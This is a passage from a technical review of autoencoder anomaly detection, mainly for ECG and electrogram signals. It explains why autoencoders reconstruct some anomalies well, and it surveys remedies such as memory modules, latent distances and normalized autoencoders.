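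In *All-in-one electrical atrial substrate indicators with deep anomaly detection*, Bindini, Pagani and colleagues (2024) compared three anomaly scores on recordings from eight patients. A VAE and an autoencoder with a memory of typical patterns used reconstruction error, while Deep SVDD used distance in its latent space. The tissue was unlabelled, so the researchers assumed most electrograms came from healthy areas. They trained each model on seven patients and tested it on the eighth.

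The three methods ranked the signals similarly, so reconstruction error had no obvious disadvantage here. Higher scores went with lower voltage, more fractionation and longer duration. Doctors already use these indicators, but Bindini and colleagues describe voltage as unspecific and say that fractionation has no agreed definition. The scores' agreement with these indicators is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that they find damaged tissue.

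The link with voltage needs particular care because Bindini and colleagues scaled every electrogram to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in voltage. The models may have detected changes in the signal's shape, since damaged tissue may alter the shape as well as weaken the signal. But they may also have detected noise, which scaling enlarges in weak signals. Noise of 0.02 mV takes up 1% of the scaled range for a 2 mV electrogram and 10% for a 0.2 mV one. Bindini and colleagues smoothed the signals before scaling, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

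A larger study had labels for the tissue but did not use reconstruction error. Uslenghi, Gigli and colleagues, in *Deep Anomaly Detection of Bipolar Electrograms for Characterizing the Atrial Substrate*, trained a normalizing flow on part of a group of 75 patients with early disease and normal tissue. The model scored each patient by how improbable their electrograms were. These scores distinguished the group's unseen patients from 46 patients with more advanced disease or a different rhythm during the recording, with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC rose to 0.95 for the 12 most severe cases. However, doctors recorded those 12 during atrial fibrillation and the early-disease group in normal rhythm, so some of the difference may come from rhythm rather than tissue.

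The model also gave high scores to early-disease patients who were not in the training set. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a patient whose signals fit the learned distribution should score about 0.5, but the threshold that best separated the groups was 0.9986. Uslenghi and colleagues suspect that the model overfit its training patients. Replacing reconstruction error with a probability therefore did not stop new patients from looking abnormal.

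### What carries over from ECG

Results from ECG are most likely to apply to repeating signals that researchers can align. Bindini and colleagues centred each electrogram on the moment when the tissue under the electrode activated, much as ECG researchers centre a beat on its R peak. The advice on scaling and window length applies to such signals almost unchanged. In EEG, an error at a particular point in the window has no fixed meaning, because no particular wave is expected there.

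Reconstruction error seems to find bad recordings in EEG, as it does in ECG. Its use for finding disease carries over less reliably. Models that work for one group of patients can fail for another, and SincVAE failed for some patients even after training on their own recordings. The ranking of models doesn't carry over either, since it reversed on the Temple data.

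## Why are some anomalies reconstructed almost perfectly?

An autoencoder trained on ordinary recordings learns to build signals from a few adjustable parts, such as the height of the QRS complex or the size of the T wave. It can combine those parts in amounts that never occurred in training. If an abnormal signal is one of these combinations, the network copies it accurately and gives it a low anomaly score. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) calls this outlier reconstruction. It provably happens in linear models, and experiments show that it happens in nonlinear ones too.

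### The linear case

Principal component analysis rebuilds a recording x as x̂ = WWᵀx. The columns of W are q fixed directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The code Wᵀx records how much of each direction x contains. Now take a signal a that consists entirely of these directions, so that a = Wc for some list of q numbers c. Its reconstruction is

â = WWᵀWc = W(WᵀW)c = Wc = a

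because WᵀW is the identity matrix. The reconstruction error is exactly zero, and it stays zero however large the numbers in c are. Bouman and Heskes use this to prove that, for any distance one cares to name, some signal lies farther than that from every training recording and still has zero error. The proof also covers autoencoders without nonlinear layers, since a fully trained one projects onto the same subspace as principal component analysis.

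Suppose two-dimensional training points lie close to the diagonal, roughly between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The best direction is then (1, 1)/√2, and the model replaces both coordinates with their average.

| Input | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9), a training point | (1, 1) | 0.01 |
| (1, −1), near the data but off the diagonal | (0, 0) | 1 |
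| (100, 100), far from the data | (100, 100) | 0 |

The point (100, 100) has a lower reconstruction error than a point the model trained on. The error measures how far an input lies from the diagonal line, which extends infinitely, while the training data occupy only a short piece of it.

### Tall beats and flat lines

Healthy heartbeats vary in height, so a model trained on them will probably use height as one of its directions. Suppose every healthy beat is roughly a scaled copy of (0.1, 1.0, 0.3), where the three values are the P wave, the R peak and the T wave in millivolts. A model with a one-number code can then reproduce every multiple of this beat. A beat ten times too tall, (1, 10, 3), and the flat line (0, 0, 0), which a detached electrode can produce, are both multiples, so both have zero error. A healthy beat with slightly unusual proportions, (0.12, 1.0, 0.28), has an error of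 about 0.0003, so it looks more anomalous than either.

A second direction allows the model to reconstruct more abnormal beats. If T waves also vary in size independently of the rest of the beat, the model may add the direction (0, 0, 1). Subtracting 0.6 times this direction from the healthy beat gives (0.1, 1.0, −0.3), a beat with an inverted T wave. An inverted T wave can be a sign that the heart muscle is getting too little blood, but this model reconstructs it perfectly. The training data contained only upright T waves, but a linear model cannot learn that the size must stay positive.

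Preprocessing and the output layer affect which of these signals a real detector misses. Scaling each beat to a fixed range removes the tall beat's extra height and amplifies the noise in a nearly flat line until it fills that range. The network that Kapsecker and Jonas trained on wearable ECGs ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps every output value between 0 and 1, so it can't reproduce a beat ten times too tall but can reproduce a flat line. A detached electrode may pick up mains interference instead of producing a flat line, and the model would probably reconstruct that interference poorly.

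### What nonlinear layers change

Most modern autoencoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Kapsecker and Jonas used them in their inner layers. On the diagonal data, a ReLU autoencoder could compute the code

z = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4)

and rebuild both coordinates as (z − 4)/2. For training points on the diagonal, the sum inside the brackets is always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the reconstruction is perfect. The point (100, 100) gives z = 204 and comes back as (100, 100), again with zero error. But (−100, −100) gives z = 0 and comes back as (−2, −2), which is an enormous error. This network detects extreme values in one direction and misses them in the other.

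Bouman and Heskes expect similar behaviour in larger networks. As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, it eventually reaches a region where no further ReLUs switch on or off. From there on the network is linear, so it can reproduce distant inputs for the same reason a linear model can. If the encoder and decoder do not match exactly in this region, the error grows with distance, perhaps slowly.

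They tested this with small networks on two-dimensional data. One network compressed each point to a single number and was trained on 100 points from a single round cluster. It reconstructed points in an area well outside the cluster nearly perfectly, and better than points in much of the area that the training data occupied. Networks trained on a banana-shaped cluster had even larger areas like this.

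Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so networks made from them were less prone to reconstructing anomalies far from the training data well. But when the training data formed two clusters, both sigmoid and ReLU networks accurately reconstructed points in part of the empty space between them. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, because the training signal shrinks as it passes through the layers.

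### Handwritten digits with a two-number code

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. Its latent code had only two numbers, so they could draw the whole latent space as a map. They decoded each point on a grid in this space into an image, fed that image back into the autoencoder, and measured how closely the output matched it.

The decoder turned the code (−4.2, −5.2), which lay outside the area that the training digits occupied, into a shape that shared features with those digits but was not a recognizable digit. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. (These errors must be sums or use some other scale, since the mean squared error of pixels between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.) In a second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, an image between the two groups mixed features of both digits.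 Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error of any training image was 1.61.

These gaps are so large partly because of how the researchers made the images. A decoder's output lacks the small irregularities of real handwriting, which a two-number code can't store, so it is easier to reconstruct than any real image. A fairer comparison would have passed the training digits through the network once and used their errors on the second pass. Even so, the network reconstructs a meaningless shape with lower error than every digit it trained on, so no error threshold could flag the shape while accepting the digits.

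Some of the well-copied images outside the crowded parts of the map were valid digits. In the network for 0 and 1, one such area contained slanted 1s, which were rare in the training data. A detector needs to generalize like this, because a new patient's healthy ECG won't match any training recording exactly.

Bouman and Heskes easily found badly placed low-error regions with some combinations of digits and random seed (which sets the network's starting weights), but not with others. In some runs, a region disappeared after one training epoch (one pass through the data) and came back after the next. Two detectors with the same design, data and average error can therefore miss different anomalies. A test set will reveal this only if it contains anomalies that one detector misses and the other catches.

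### Several normal types in one training set

The mixture of 0 and 1 is especially relevant to filters that must accept several known diseases. In a test that resembles withholding a disease from an ECG training set, Yoon and colleagues trained on nine of the ten digits and checked whether the tenth had higher reconstruction errors. The AUC for a plain autoencoder was 0.902 when the missing digit was 8, but 0.542 for 7, 0.537 for 9 and 0.131 for 1. Yoon and colleagues point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, so a network that has learned 4 and 7 already has the parts for a 9. A VAE did better on average, but its AUC for the digit 1 was only 0.391.

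Yamaç and colleagues describe this geometrically, treating each normal type as a flat surface, such as a line or plane, in the space of all possible signals. The "union" contains every point on at least one of these surfaces, and a good detector should reproduce only those points. The "join" contains every sum of points from different surfaces, so it also includes mixtures that belong to no type. The "meet" contains only the points that all the surfaces share.

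A linear autoencoder that reproduces the whole union must also reproduce the whole join. Its outputs form a single flat surface, so if that surface contains two different lines through the origin, it also contains the plane they span. Yamaç and colleagues call the resulting failure "join blindness". A nonlinear network can avoid it, but the usual training loss doesn't require it to. The same group trained three small networks on two normal types and tested them on anomalies that mixed the two.

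| Network | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The first network copies everything well. The third has too small a code and copies everything badly, including the normal data.

When the code is too small, a linear model has to drop some directions, and it tends to keep those that all the normal types share. Suppose there are M equally common types. Shared directions have variance σ²_shared, and each type has directions of its own with variance σ²_own. Only one recording in M uses any particular type's own directions, so their variance over the whole training set is σ²_own / M. If the types' own directions are at right angles to one another, the best linear autoencoder keeps the shared directions first whenever

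σ²_shared > σ²_own / M

For example, suppose the shared variance is 1 and each type's own variance is 4. With two types, the type-specific directions count for 4/2 = 2, so the model keeps them first. With five types, they count for 4/5 = 0.8, so the model keeps the shared directions first and may have no room left for the type-specific ones. If so, it produces large errors on normal data. Yamaç and colleagues call this preference for shared directions "meet preference".

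In an ECG training set with several diseases, the shared directions might include the overall height of the beat, and a disease's own directions might include a widened QRS complex. A small code could then cause false alarms on diseases in the training data, especially rare ones. By the same calculation, a disease that makes up 5% of the recordings and has variance 4 in its own direction contributes only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. A large code would keep that direction but might also let the network copy mixtures of familiar diseases, which could be one reason for the low AUCs on withheld diseases.

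The proofs assume that the network maps each input to the nearest signal it can produce. Real autoencoders often don't, and their errors can then be larger than the theory predicts. The condition on variances also applies only to linear models. However, two results from a rerun of the experiment on the digits 4, 5 and 7 are consistent with the theory. Increasing the code from 2 to 9 numbers raised the AUC for detecting the other digits from 0.866 to 0.893, so the original code was probably too small. The larger network still reconstructed the digit 1 with low error, and a 1 resembles a stroke of a 4 or a 7.

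Which types count as normal matters more than how many there are. Yamaç and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.893 with three normal digits and 0.704 with seven, but 0.910 with five that included the digit 1. In that case the detector did not have to reject 1s, because they counted as normal.

### Does a small code prevent the failure?

Many researchers think autoencoders reconstruct anomalies well because the networks learn to copy every input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". A fully connected layer computes y = xw + b, where w is a matrix of weights and b is a bias. If w is square, training can move it towards the identity matrix and b towards zero, so the layer returns any input nearly unchanged. A convolutional layer can do the same by giving all its weight to the central sample.

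You et al. tested this on photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and materials. Their networks reconstructed features that another network had extracted from the photographs. When one network trained on all 15 kinds together, its reconstruction error kept falling, but its defect detection improved only up to a point and then dropped sharply. With a separate network for each kind, detection kept improving. They concluded that a varied training set makes a network more likely to copy its input, since the alternative is to learn what every kind looks like. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) disputes part of this. In its toy experiments, a plain autoencoder also copied its input when trained on only one class, and adding a second class caused a separate problem, interference between the two classes.

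Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a small enough code prevents an autoencoder from copying every input. Suppose one linear layer compresses D features into a code of d numbers and another expands the code back to D features. To copy every possible input, the product of the two weight matrices would have to equal the D × D identity matrix. That gives D² equations with only 2Dd adjustable weights, so Cai and colleagues conclude that no solution exists if d is less than D/2. In fact, linear layers can't copy every input whenever d is less than D, because their output varies in at most d independent directions.

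They also trained autoencoders with codes of different sizes on two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). The table shows the AUC for detecting abnormal images.

| Code size | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
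| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code size of 4 was best for the X-rays but much too small for the Brain Tumor collection. Cai and colleagues explain this with information theory. Ideally, the code holds exactly as much information as normal images contain. With less, the network can't rebuild normal images, and with more, it can also encode a lesion. Nobody knows how to measure the right amount in advance. According to *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, researchers still find the best code size from test results, which requires the labelled anomalies that the method was supposed to do without.

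Even the best code size leaves many anomalies undetected. The highest AUC on VinDr-CXR was 0.613, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks reconstructed some abnormal regions even when the code was small enough to rule out the shortcut. A code that small guarantees that the network copies some inputs badly, but those inputs may not be the anomalies. The model that reproduced (100, 100) had a code half the size of its input, and Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code for their digits to show that the shortcut wasn't responsible.

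To measure how much code size matters when only one digit is normal, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a separate autoencoder for each digit at ten code sizes, from 2 to 798 numbers. When 2 was the normal digit, the AUC fell from 0.900 with a code of 4 to 0.696 with 64 and 0.652 with 798, but when 1 was the normal digit, it was at least 0.998 at every size. Denouden and colleagues suggest that some anomalies lie close to the surface of signals that the decoder can produce, but far from all the training data on that surface.

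In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) question whether networks without a bottleneck learn to copy everything at all. They removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as large as the input, by adding skip connections (paths that carry information around the code directly to the decoder), or both. For plain autoencoders, the results depended on the data:

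- With photographs of everyday objects as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUC rose from 0.686 to 0.820 when they made both changes. Enlarging the code alone gave 0.692.
- With pictures of clothing as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, it fell from 0.986 to 0.858.
- With sensor readings from a hydraulic machine, it rose from 0.879 to 0.908.

These networks did not copy every input perfectly, because a network that did would have an AUC of 0.5. Yong and Brintrup attribute this to the nonlinear layers and to the randomness and penalties in ordinary training. But they trained the image networks for only 20 epochs, and You and colleagues saw detection get worse after longer training, so more training might have brought the networks closer to copying everything.

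In other experiments, autoencoders came close to copying whatever they were given. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder that encoded two-dimensional data as three numbers became almost an identity function. Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reproduce fine detail in clean photographs. It copied strongly blurred photographs nearly as accurately, and its AUC averaged 0.504 across 16 tests with blur, rain, noise and underwater images.

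These findings are compatible if copying everything is only the extreme case. A large code makes it possible, and long training on varied data seems to make it more likely. A small code rules it out, but the network can still copy some signals well, and training doesn't limit these to normal recordings. Reducing the code size of an ECG detector is therefore worth trying, but a low average error on healthy recordings doesn't show that the size is right. *Automatic Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Single-Lead ECG Using Deep Learning* used the average reconstruction error of a recording's heartbeats to find noisy ECGs. The autoencoder with the highest AUC for noise reconstructed heartbeats less accurately than one of the others tested.

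### Anomalies hidden in the training data

Bouman and Heskes cite several studies that found autoencoders fairly easily learn to reconstruct anomalies in their training data, which makes the autoencoders useless as detectors.

An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct large anomalies from fewer hidden examples in its training data than small ones. A linear model keeps the directions with the most variance, and a type of anomaly with typical size A that occurs in a share p of the recordings adds a variance of roughly p × A². If the lowest-variance direction the model keeps has a variance of 0.01 mV² (normal variation of about 0.1 mV), a 1 mV electrode artifact adds the same amount when it occurs in 1% of recordings (0.01 × 1² = 0.01). At any higher rate, the model will give the artifact a direction of its own. An ST shift of 0.1 mV would have to occur in every recording to add as much variance.

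By this estimate, large artifacts are the contaminants most likely to teach the network something unwanted. A training set of ECGs with normal diagnoses may contain many of them, and the network then learns to copy the noise. This is harmful if the detector is meant to find unusable signals, but may be helpful if it is meant to find disease and ignore noise.

A detector can work even if its training data includes a small share of abnormal beats. Kapsecker and Jonas left 1.6% of them in the training data and detected most ventricular beats, although with many false alarms. They did not train on a cleaned dataset for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the contamination reduced performance.

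### Why simple signals get low scores

Autoencoders tend to reconstruct outliers well when the outliers are simpler than the training data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) calls this tendency "complexity bias". The collaboration encountered outlier reconstruction while searching for unknown kinds of particle jets at CERN. Among digits, 1 is the simplest, and it was the hardest for an autoencoder to detect as an anomaly and the easiest to learn as the normal class.

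Yoon and colleagues measured the effect with models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the AUC for three kinds of anomaly. Glow is a normalizing flow, and PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Both score an image by how improbable it is.

| Model | Images of one uniform shade | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.006 | 0.175 | 1.0 |
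| VAE, reconstruction error | 0.002 | 0.191 | 1.0 |
| Glow | 0.384 | 0.260 | 1.0 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.000 | 0.074 | 1.0 |

All four models detected noise perfectly. For the autoencoder, however, uniform images almost always had a lower error than real photographs.

Blurring has a similar effect. Yamaç and colleagues found that a VAE trained on clean photographs reconstructed strongly blurred ones with about a ninth of the squared error it had on clean ones. The VAE mainly reproduced coarse structure, and blurring had removed the fine detail that the VAE would have got wrong.

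The failure of Glow and PixelCNN++ is surprising because they are proper probability models. The total probability of all possible images must be 1, so making the training images more probable makes other images less probable overall. Reconstruction error has no such constraint, and *NAE, Statistically* (2026) notes that it lacks a proper statistical interpretation. But a fixed total doesn't determine which images become less probable. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the design of these models makes them favour simple images, and cite evidence that the models assign lower probability to more complex ones.

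A flat ECG trace is the closest equivalent of the blank image. Suppose healthy recordings contain muscle noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 mV, which the network can't reproduce. Even if it reconstructs every heartbeat perfectly, the mean squared error on these recordings will be about 0.03² = 0.0009 mV². If it reproduces a flat trace to within 0.01 mV, the error is at most 0.0001 mV², or a ninth as much. A flat trace can mean a detached electrode or a heart that has stopped beating, but this detector would score it among the most normal recordings. A separate rule that flags any trace with almost no variation would catch it with very little computation.

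### Searching for abnormal signals that the network copies well

A standard test set shows only how a detector handles the anomalies someone has collected. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users also search the trained network for anomalies it would miss. With the encoder g and decoder f, each code z produces an artificial signal f(z), whose error is

s(f(z)) = (1/n) × ‖f(z) − f(g(f(z)))‖²

The search looks for codes where this error is low and the signal is abnormal. For an ECG detector it could go as follows:

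1. Encode the healthy training recordings to find out which parts of the latent space they occupy.
2. Choose many codes between and beyond these areas, and decode each one into a signal.
3. Run each signal through the whole autoencoder and record its error.
4. Change the code in small steps that lower the error, while keeping it away from the healthy codes.
5. Show the signals that would pass the alarm threshold to a cardiologist, mixed with decoded healthy signals so that the cardiologist doesn't know which are which.

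A grid is enough for a two-number code, where 100 values per number give 10,000 signals. For a 12-number code like Kapsecker and Jonas's, even ten values per number would give a trillion, which is why step 4 uses an optimizer. Bouman and Heskes suggest projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error downhill and moves the code back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Yoon and colleagues add a little random noise to every step so that the search can reach more than one low-error region. They built their search into training as a repair, but it can also check a finished network. The choice of starting points also matters, because an ordinary latent space has no edge and a computer can't draw points evenly from all of it. *NAE, Statistically* avoids this problem in one of its models by restricting the codes to the surface of a sphere.

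The cardiologist's judgment is needed because a low error far from the training codes isn't always a fault, as the slanted 1s showed. A decoded signal might also be one that no patient or electrode could produce, and missing it would do little harm.

The search can also miss real failures. It tests only signals that the decoder produces, but many different recordings can share one code and have different reconstruction errors. It is therefore worth adding handmade signals, such as a flat line, healthy beats at twice and ten times their normal height, beats with the P wave removed or the T wave inverted, and averages of recordings from two known diseases. These should go through the same filtering and scaling as real recordings. Low-error regions can appear or vanish from one training epoch to the next, so the search has to use the exact version of the network that will run in the clinic and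 has to be repeated after every retraining.

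## Which changes to the model stop it from reconstructing anomalies?

An autoencoder's usual training loss does not keep the error on anomalies high. Researchers have tried restricting the code that the decoder receives, changing the loss, and replacing the task of copying the input with a harder one. Most of these changes raise the AUC on some test set, but it is more useful to know whether a change forces the error up on any signal far from the training data.

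### Rebuilding only from stored patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, placed a memory between the encoder and the decoder. Their network, MemAE, stores N codes, m₁ to m_N, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The decoder never receives the input's own code z. It receives a weighted average of the stored codes:

ẑ = Σ wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ))

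Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and −1 for codes that point in opposite directions. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so ẑ always lies within the region that the stored codes enclose. If a code holds only the height of a beat, and the memory stores heights of 0.8 and 1.2 mV, every rebuilt beat is between 0.8 and 1.2 mV tall. A flat line and a beat ten times too tall therefore both get large errors, although a linear autoencoder can copy both perfectly.

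The memory therefore limits what the network can copy far from the training data, but it still allows mixtures of normal types, such as (0.5, 0.5) when it stores (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Unsupervised Identification and Replay-based Detection (UIRD) for New Category Anomaly Detection* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a system in which this could happen. The system uses a memory model to flag new types of heartbeat and retrains it on each type after it appears. The model learns normal beats and premature ventricular contractions before fusion beats appear. In a fusion beat, a normal impulse and an ectopic one activate the ventricles together, so the waveform is a hybrid of two stored types, and the memory may be able to rebuild it.

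Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a blend of many stored codes can reproduce an anomaly, so they set every weight below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. Without the threshold, the weight is spread across many codes. Because the cosine stays between −1 and 1, the largest weight is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest, so with 2,000 stored codes none can contribute more than about 0.4%. In *Diversity-Measurable Anomaly Detection* (2023), the decoder receives only one stored code. This prevents blending, but the model then needs another way to handle ordinary variation.

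MemAE's measured gains are modest. When one class of image was treated as normal, it raised the average AUC from 0.962 to 0.975 on handwritten digits and from 0.571 to 0.609 on small colour photographs. The threshold and a related penalty accounted for only about 0.003 of each gain. The memory adds almost no computing time. According to *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2020), the theoretical reasons why the memory helps were still unclear.

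For single heartbeats, the main evidence comes from MadeGAN, which combines a memory of 2,000 codes with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Deep Learning with Generative Adversarial Network for Automatic Cardiac Diagnosis*, measured these AUCs on MIT-BIH:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| With adversarial training | 0.941 (BeatGAN) | 0.954 (MadeGAN) |

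MadeGAN was trained on 90% of the normal beats and tested on the rest, and the paper doesn't mention keeping patients separate. The model also has a penalty meant to make it use few stored codes, but this is the sum of the absolute weights. Since the weights are positive and add up to 1, that sum is always 1 and the penalty has no effect. As published, MadeGAN blends all 2,000 codes for every beat, so its higher AUC can't come from choosing a few normal patterns.

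*Pacing Electrocardiogram Detection With Memory-Based Autoencoder and Metric Learning* (Ge, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used an autoencoder with a memory to recognize ECGs from people with pacemakers, which trigger heartbeats electrically. The dataset has 400 paced and 400 ordinary ten-second recordings, all of good quality. Adding the memory raised the F1 score from 0.884 to 0.918. If the test set was a quarter of the dataset, the improvement amounts to about seven fewer mistakes.

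This experiment is closer to classification than to anomaly detection. Ge and colleagues assign a recording to the class whose model reconstructs it with the lowest error. They therefore need labelled examples of every class, and a recording that belongs to none of these classes still gets one of their labels.

### Adding a distance between codes

The memory prevents unusual codes from reaching the decoder. One can also leave the network unchanged and raise the score when a code is unusual. Denouden and colleagues do this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code z lies from the average training code μ, in units of the training codes' own spread:

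M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ))

C is the covariance matrix of the training codes, which records how much each number in the code varies and which numbers vary together. The new anomaly score is

M(g(x)) / σ_M + s(x) / σ_s

where g is the encoder, s(x) is the reconstruction error, and σ_M and σ_s are the standard deviations of the two terms on normal validation data. Dividing by them stops either term from dominating.

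This helps, for example, with the linear model that compresses points near a diagonal line to one number. The model reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error, but its code for that point is about 141. If the training codes are spread evenly between −1.4 and 1.4, their standard deviation is about 0.8, so a code of 141 is more than 170 standard deviations from their average.

Denouden and colleagues tested the combined score with one digit as the normal class. It usually raised the AUC, sometimes by a lot, but not for every digit and code size:

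| Normal digit | Code size | Error alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 798 | 0.905 | 0.802 |

With codes of 512 or 798 numbers, the combined score often did worse than reconstruction error alone. The training set had only about 5,000 images per digit, which may be too few to estimate such a large covariance matrix well.

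An anomaly can share its code with normal data. Yamaç and colleagues found that a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 gave 8s codes close to those of 5s. A distance between codes misses such an 8, but the combined score still detects it, because the decoder turns the 5-like code into a 5-like image and the reconstruction error is large. Both terms are small only if the input resembles something that the decoder produces from a code near the training average. This constrains the score far from the data without retraining the network.

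Anomalies can still get through when the normal recordings form more than one group. If two groups have codes around −3 and 3, the average is 0, and a code of 0 gets the smallest possible distance although it belongs to neither group. A filter that has to accept several known diseases would face this problem. Denouden and colleagues leave the case of several normal classes to future work.

Small changes in the signal can also go undetected. Suppose a 0.1 mV shift of the ST segment doesn't change the code, and the segment fills a tenth of the window. The shift then adds only 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 mV² to the mean squared error, about as much as muscle noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 mV.

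On ECGs, Kapsecker and Jonas got their best results by adding a latent distance to the reconstruction error, but Lüer and colleagues found that a similar term usually made little difference.

### Normalized autoencoders

The most direct repair is to make low error costly wherever there are no training data. In a normalized autoencoder, Yoon and colleagues convert the reconstruction error into a probability:

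p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−s(x)/T) over all possible signals, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training maximizes the probability of the training recordings by lowering their error and raising the error of all other signals, which makes Ω smaller.

Nobody can compute Ω for a signal with hundreds of values, but training depends only on how Ω changes. Each step lowers the error on a batch of training recordings and raises it on a batch of artificial signals drawn from p itself. Suppose only three signals exist: a healthy beat and a flat line, both with an error of 0.1, and a burst of noise with an error of 3. With T = 1, their probabilities are 49%, 49% and 3%. About half of the artificial signals are flat lines, but the training set contains none, so training keeps raising the flat line's error until the network rarely generates one. Training also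 raises the error on artificial healthy beats, but it lowers the error on the real ones in the training set by more.

The method works only if the artificial signals include the anomalies that the network copies well. To generate these signals, it uses the same noisy downhill search that can check a finished network. A common shortcut starts the search from training recordings and takes only a few steps. Yoon and colleagues show that this search never reaches low-error regions far from those recordings, so training leaves them unchanged. They instead start from the decoder's outputs, which usually have low error even far from the training recordings.

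The CMS Collaboration trained a normalized autoencoder on simulated particle jets. Once the error on the training data had stopped falling, the network could still reduce its loss by raising the error on artificial data without limit. The errors grew so large that the search for new artificial samples jumped to the edge of the permitted range. A modified loss, which depended only on how close the two average errors were, prevented this. But after about 4,000 epochs, the low-error region began to spread over the anomalies. The AUC fell while the two averages stayed equal, so detecting the problem required labelled anomalies.

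The collaboration's 2025 version, the Wasserstein normalized autoencoder, compares the signals themselves. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the artificial signals must move to become the real ones, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. If the real values are 0 and 1 and the artificial ones are 0 and 5, the distance is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. When the low-error region spreads, the artificial signals spread with it and the distance rises. Training minimizes this distance directly, and its lowest value on validation data shows when to stop.

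A plain autoencoder had an AUC close to 0.5 on these jets, even with a code of only two numbers. The Wasserstein version separated the anomalies well, even when every hidden layer was larger than the input. This is strong evidence that the loss, not a small code, kept the error high outside the training data. Training can take up to ten times as long as for the earlier normalized autoencoder, but scoring a new input takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder.

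It is unclear whether this would work on an ECG. Neither group tested physiological recordings, and Yoon and colleagues used images and two-dimensional data. Each jet consisted of 8 numbers, while a BeatGAN beat has 320 and a twelve-lead recording has thousands. The number of possible signals grows very quickly with the number of values, so a search of practical length may miss many of the regions that need correction.

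### Training on known or made-up anomalies

Labelled anomalies offer a simpler way to raise the error. Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023), in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, train the network to copy normal inputs but to turn known anomalies into something else:

loss = (1 − y) × ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × y × ‖F(x) − x̂‖²

The label y is 0 for a normal input and 1 for an anomaly, and λ sets the weight of anomalies in the loss. F(x) is the incorrect output that the network is trained to produce for an anomaly. By default it is 1 − x, which inverts the input. Because F(x) is a fixed target, the network can't keep reducing its loss by increasing the error on anomalies without limit.

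In one experiment, the digit 8 was normal and the training set included 100 labelled anomalies from the digits 1, 3, 5 and 9. The AUC for detecting 1s rose from 0.278 to 0.985. For digits absent from training, the AUC rose by 0.002 to 0.064, but the plain autoencoder already had an AUC of at least 0.927 on them. The only digit it had detected poorly was the 1, which was among the labelled anomalies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can correct a serious failure on a type of anomaly absent from training.

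ECG researchers would have to choose F carefully. If they scale the signal to between 0 and 1 and a flat line sits at 0.5, the flat line's negative (1 − 0.5) is also 0.5, and the network would learn to copy the flat line perfectly.

Made-up anomalies avoid the need for labels. Angiulli and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers alter a normal input and train the network to return the original. The network should then also turn real anomalies into something normal. Yamaç and colleagues extend this idea with a loss called "Dynamic Push and Pull". They add a disturbance to a normal signal x to get x̃, pass x̃ through the network to get x̂, and minimize

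d(x̂, x) + max(0, α × d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃))

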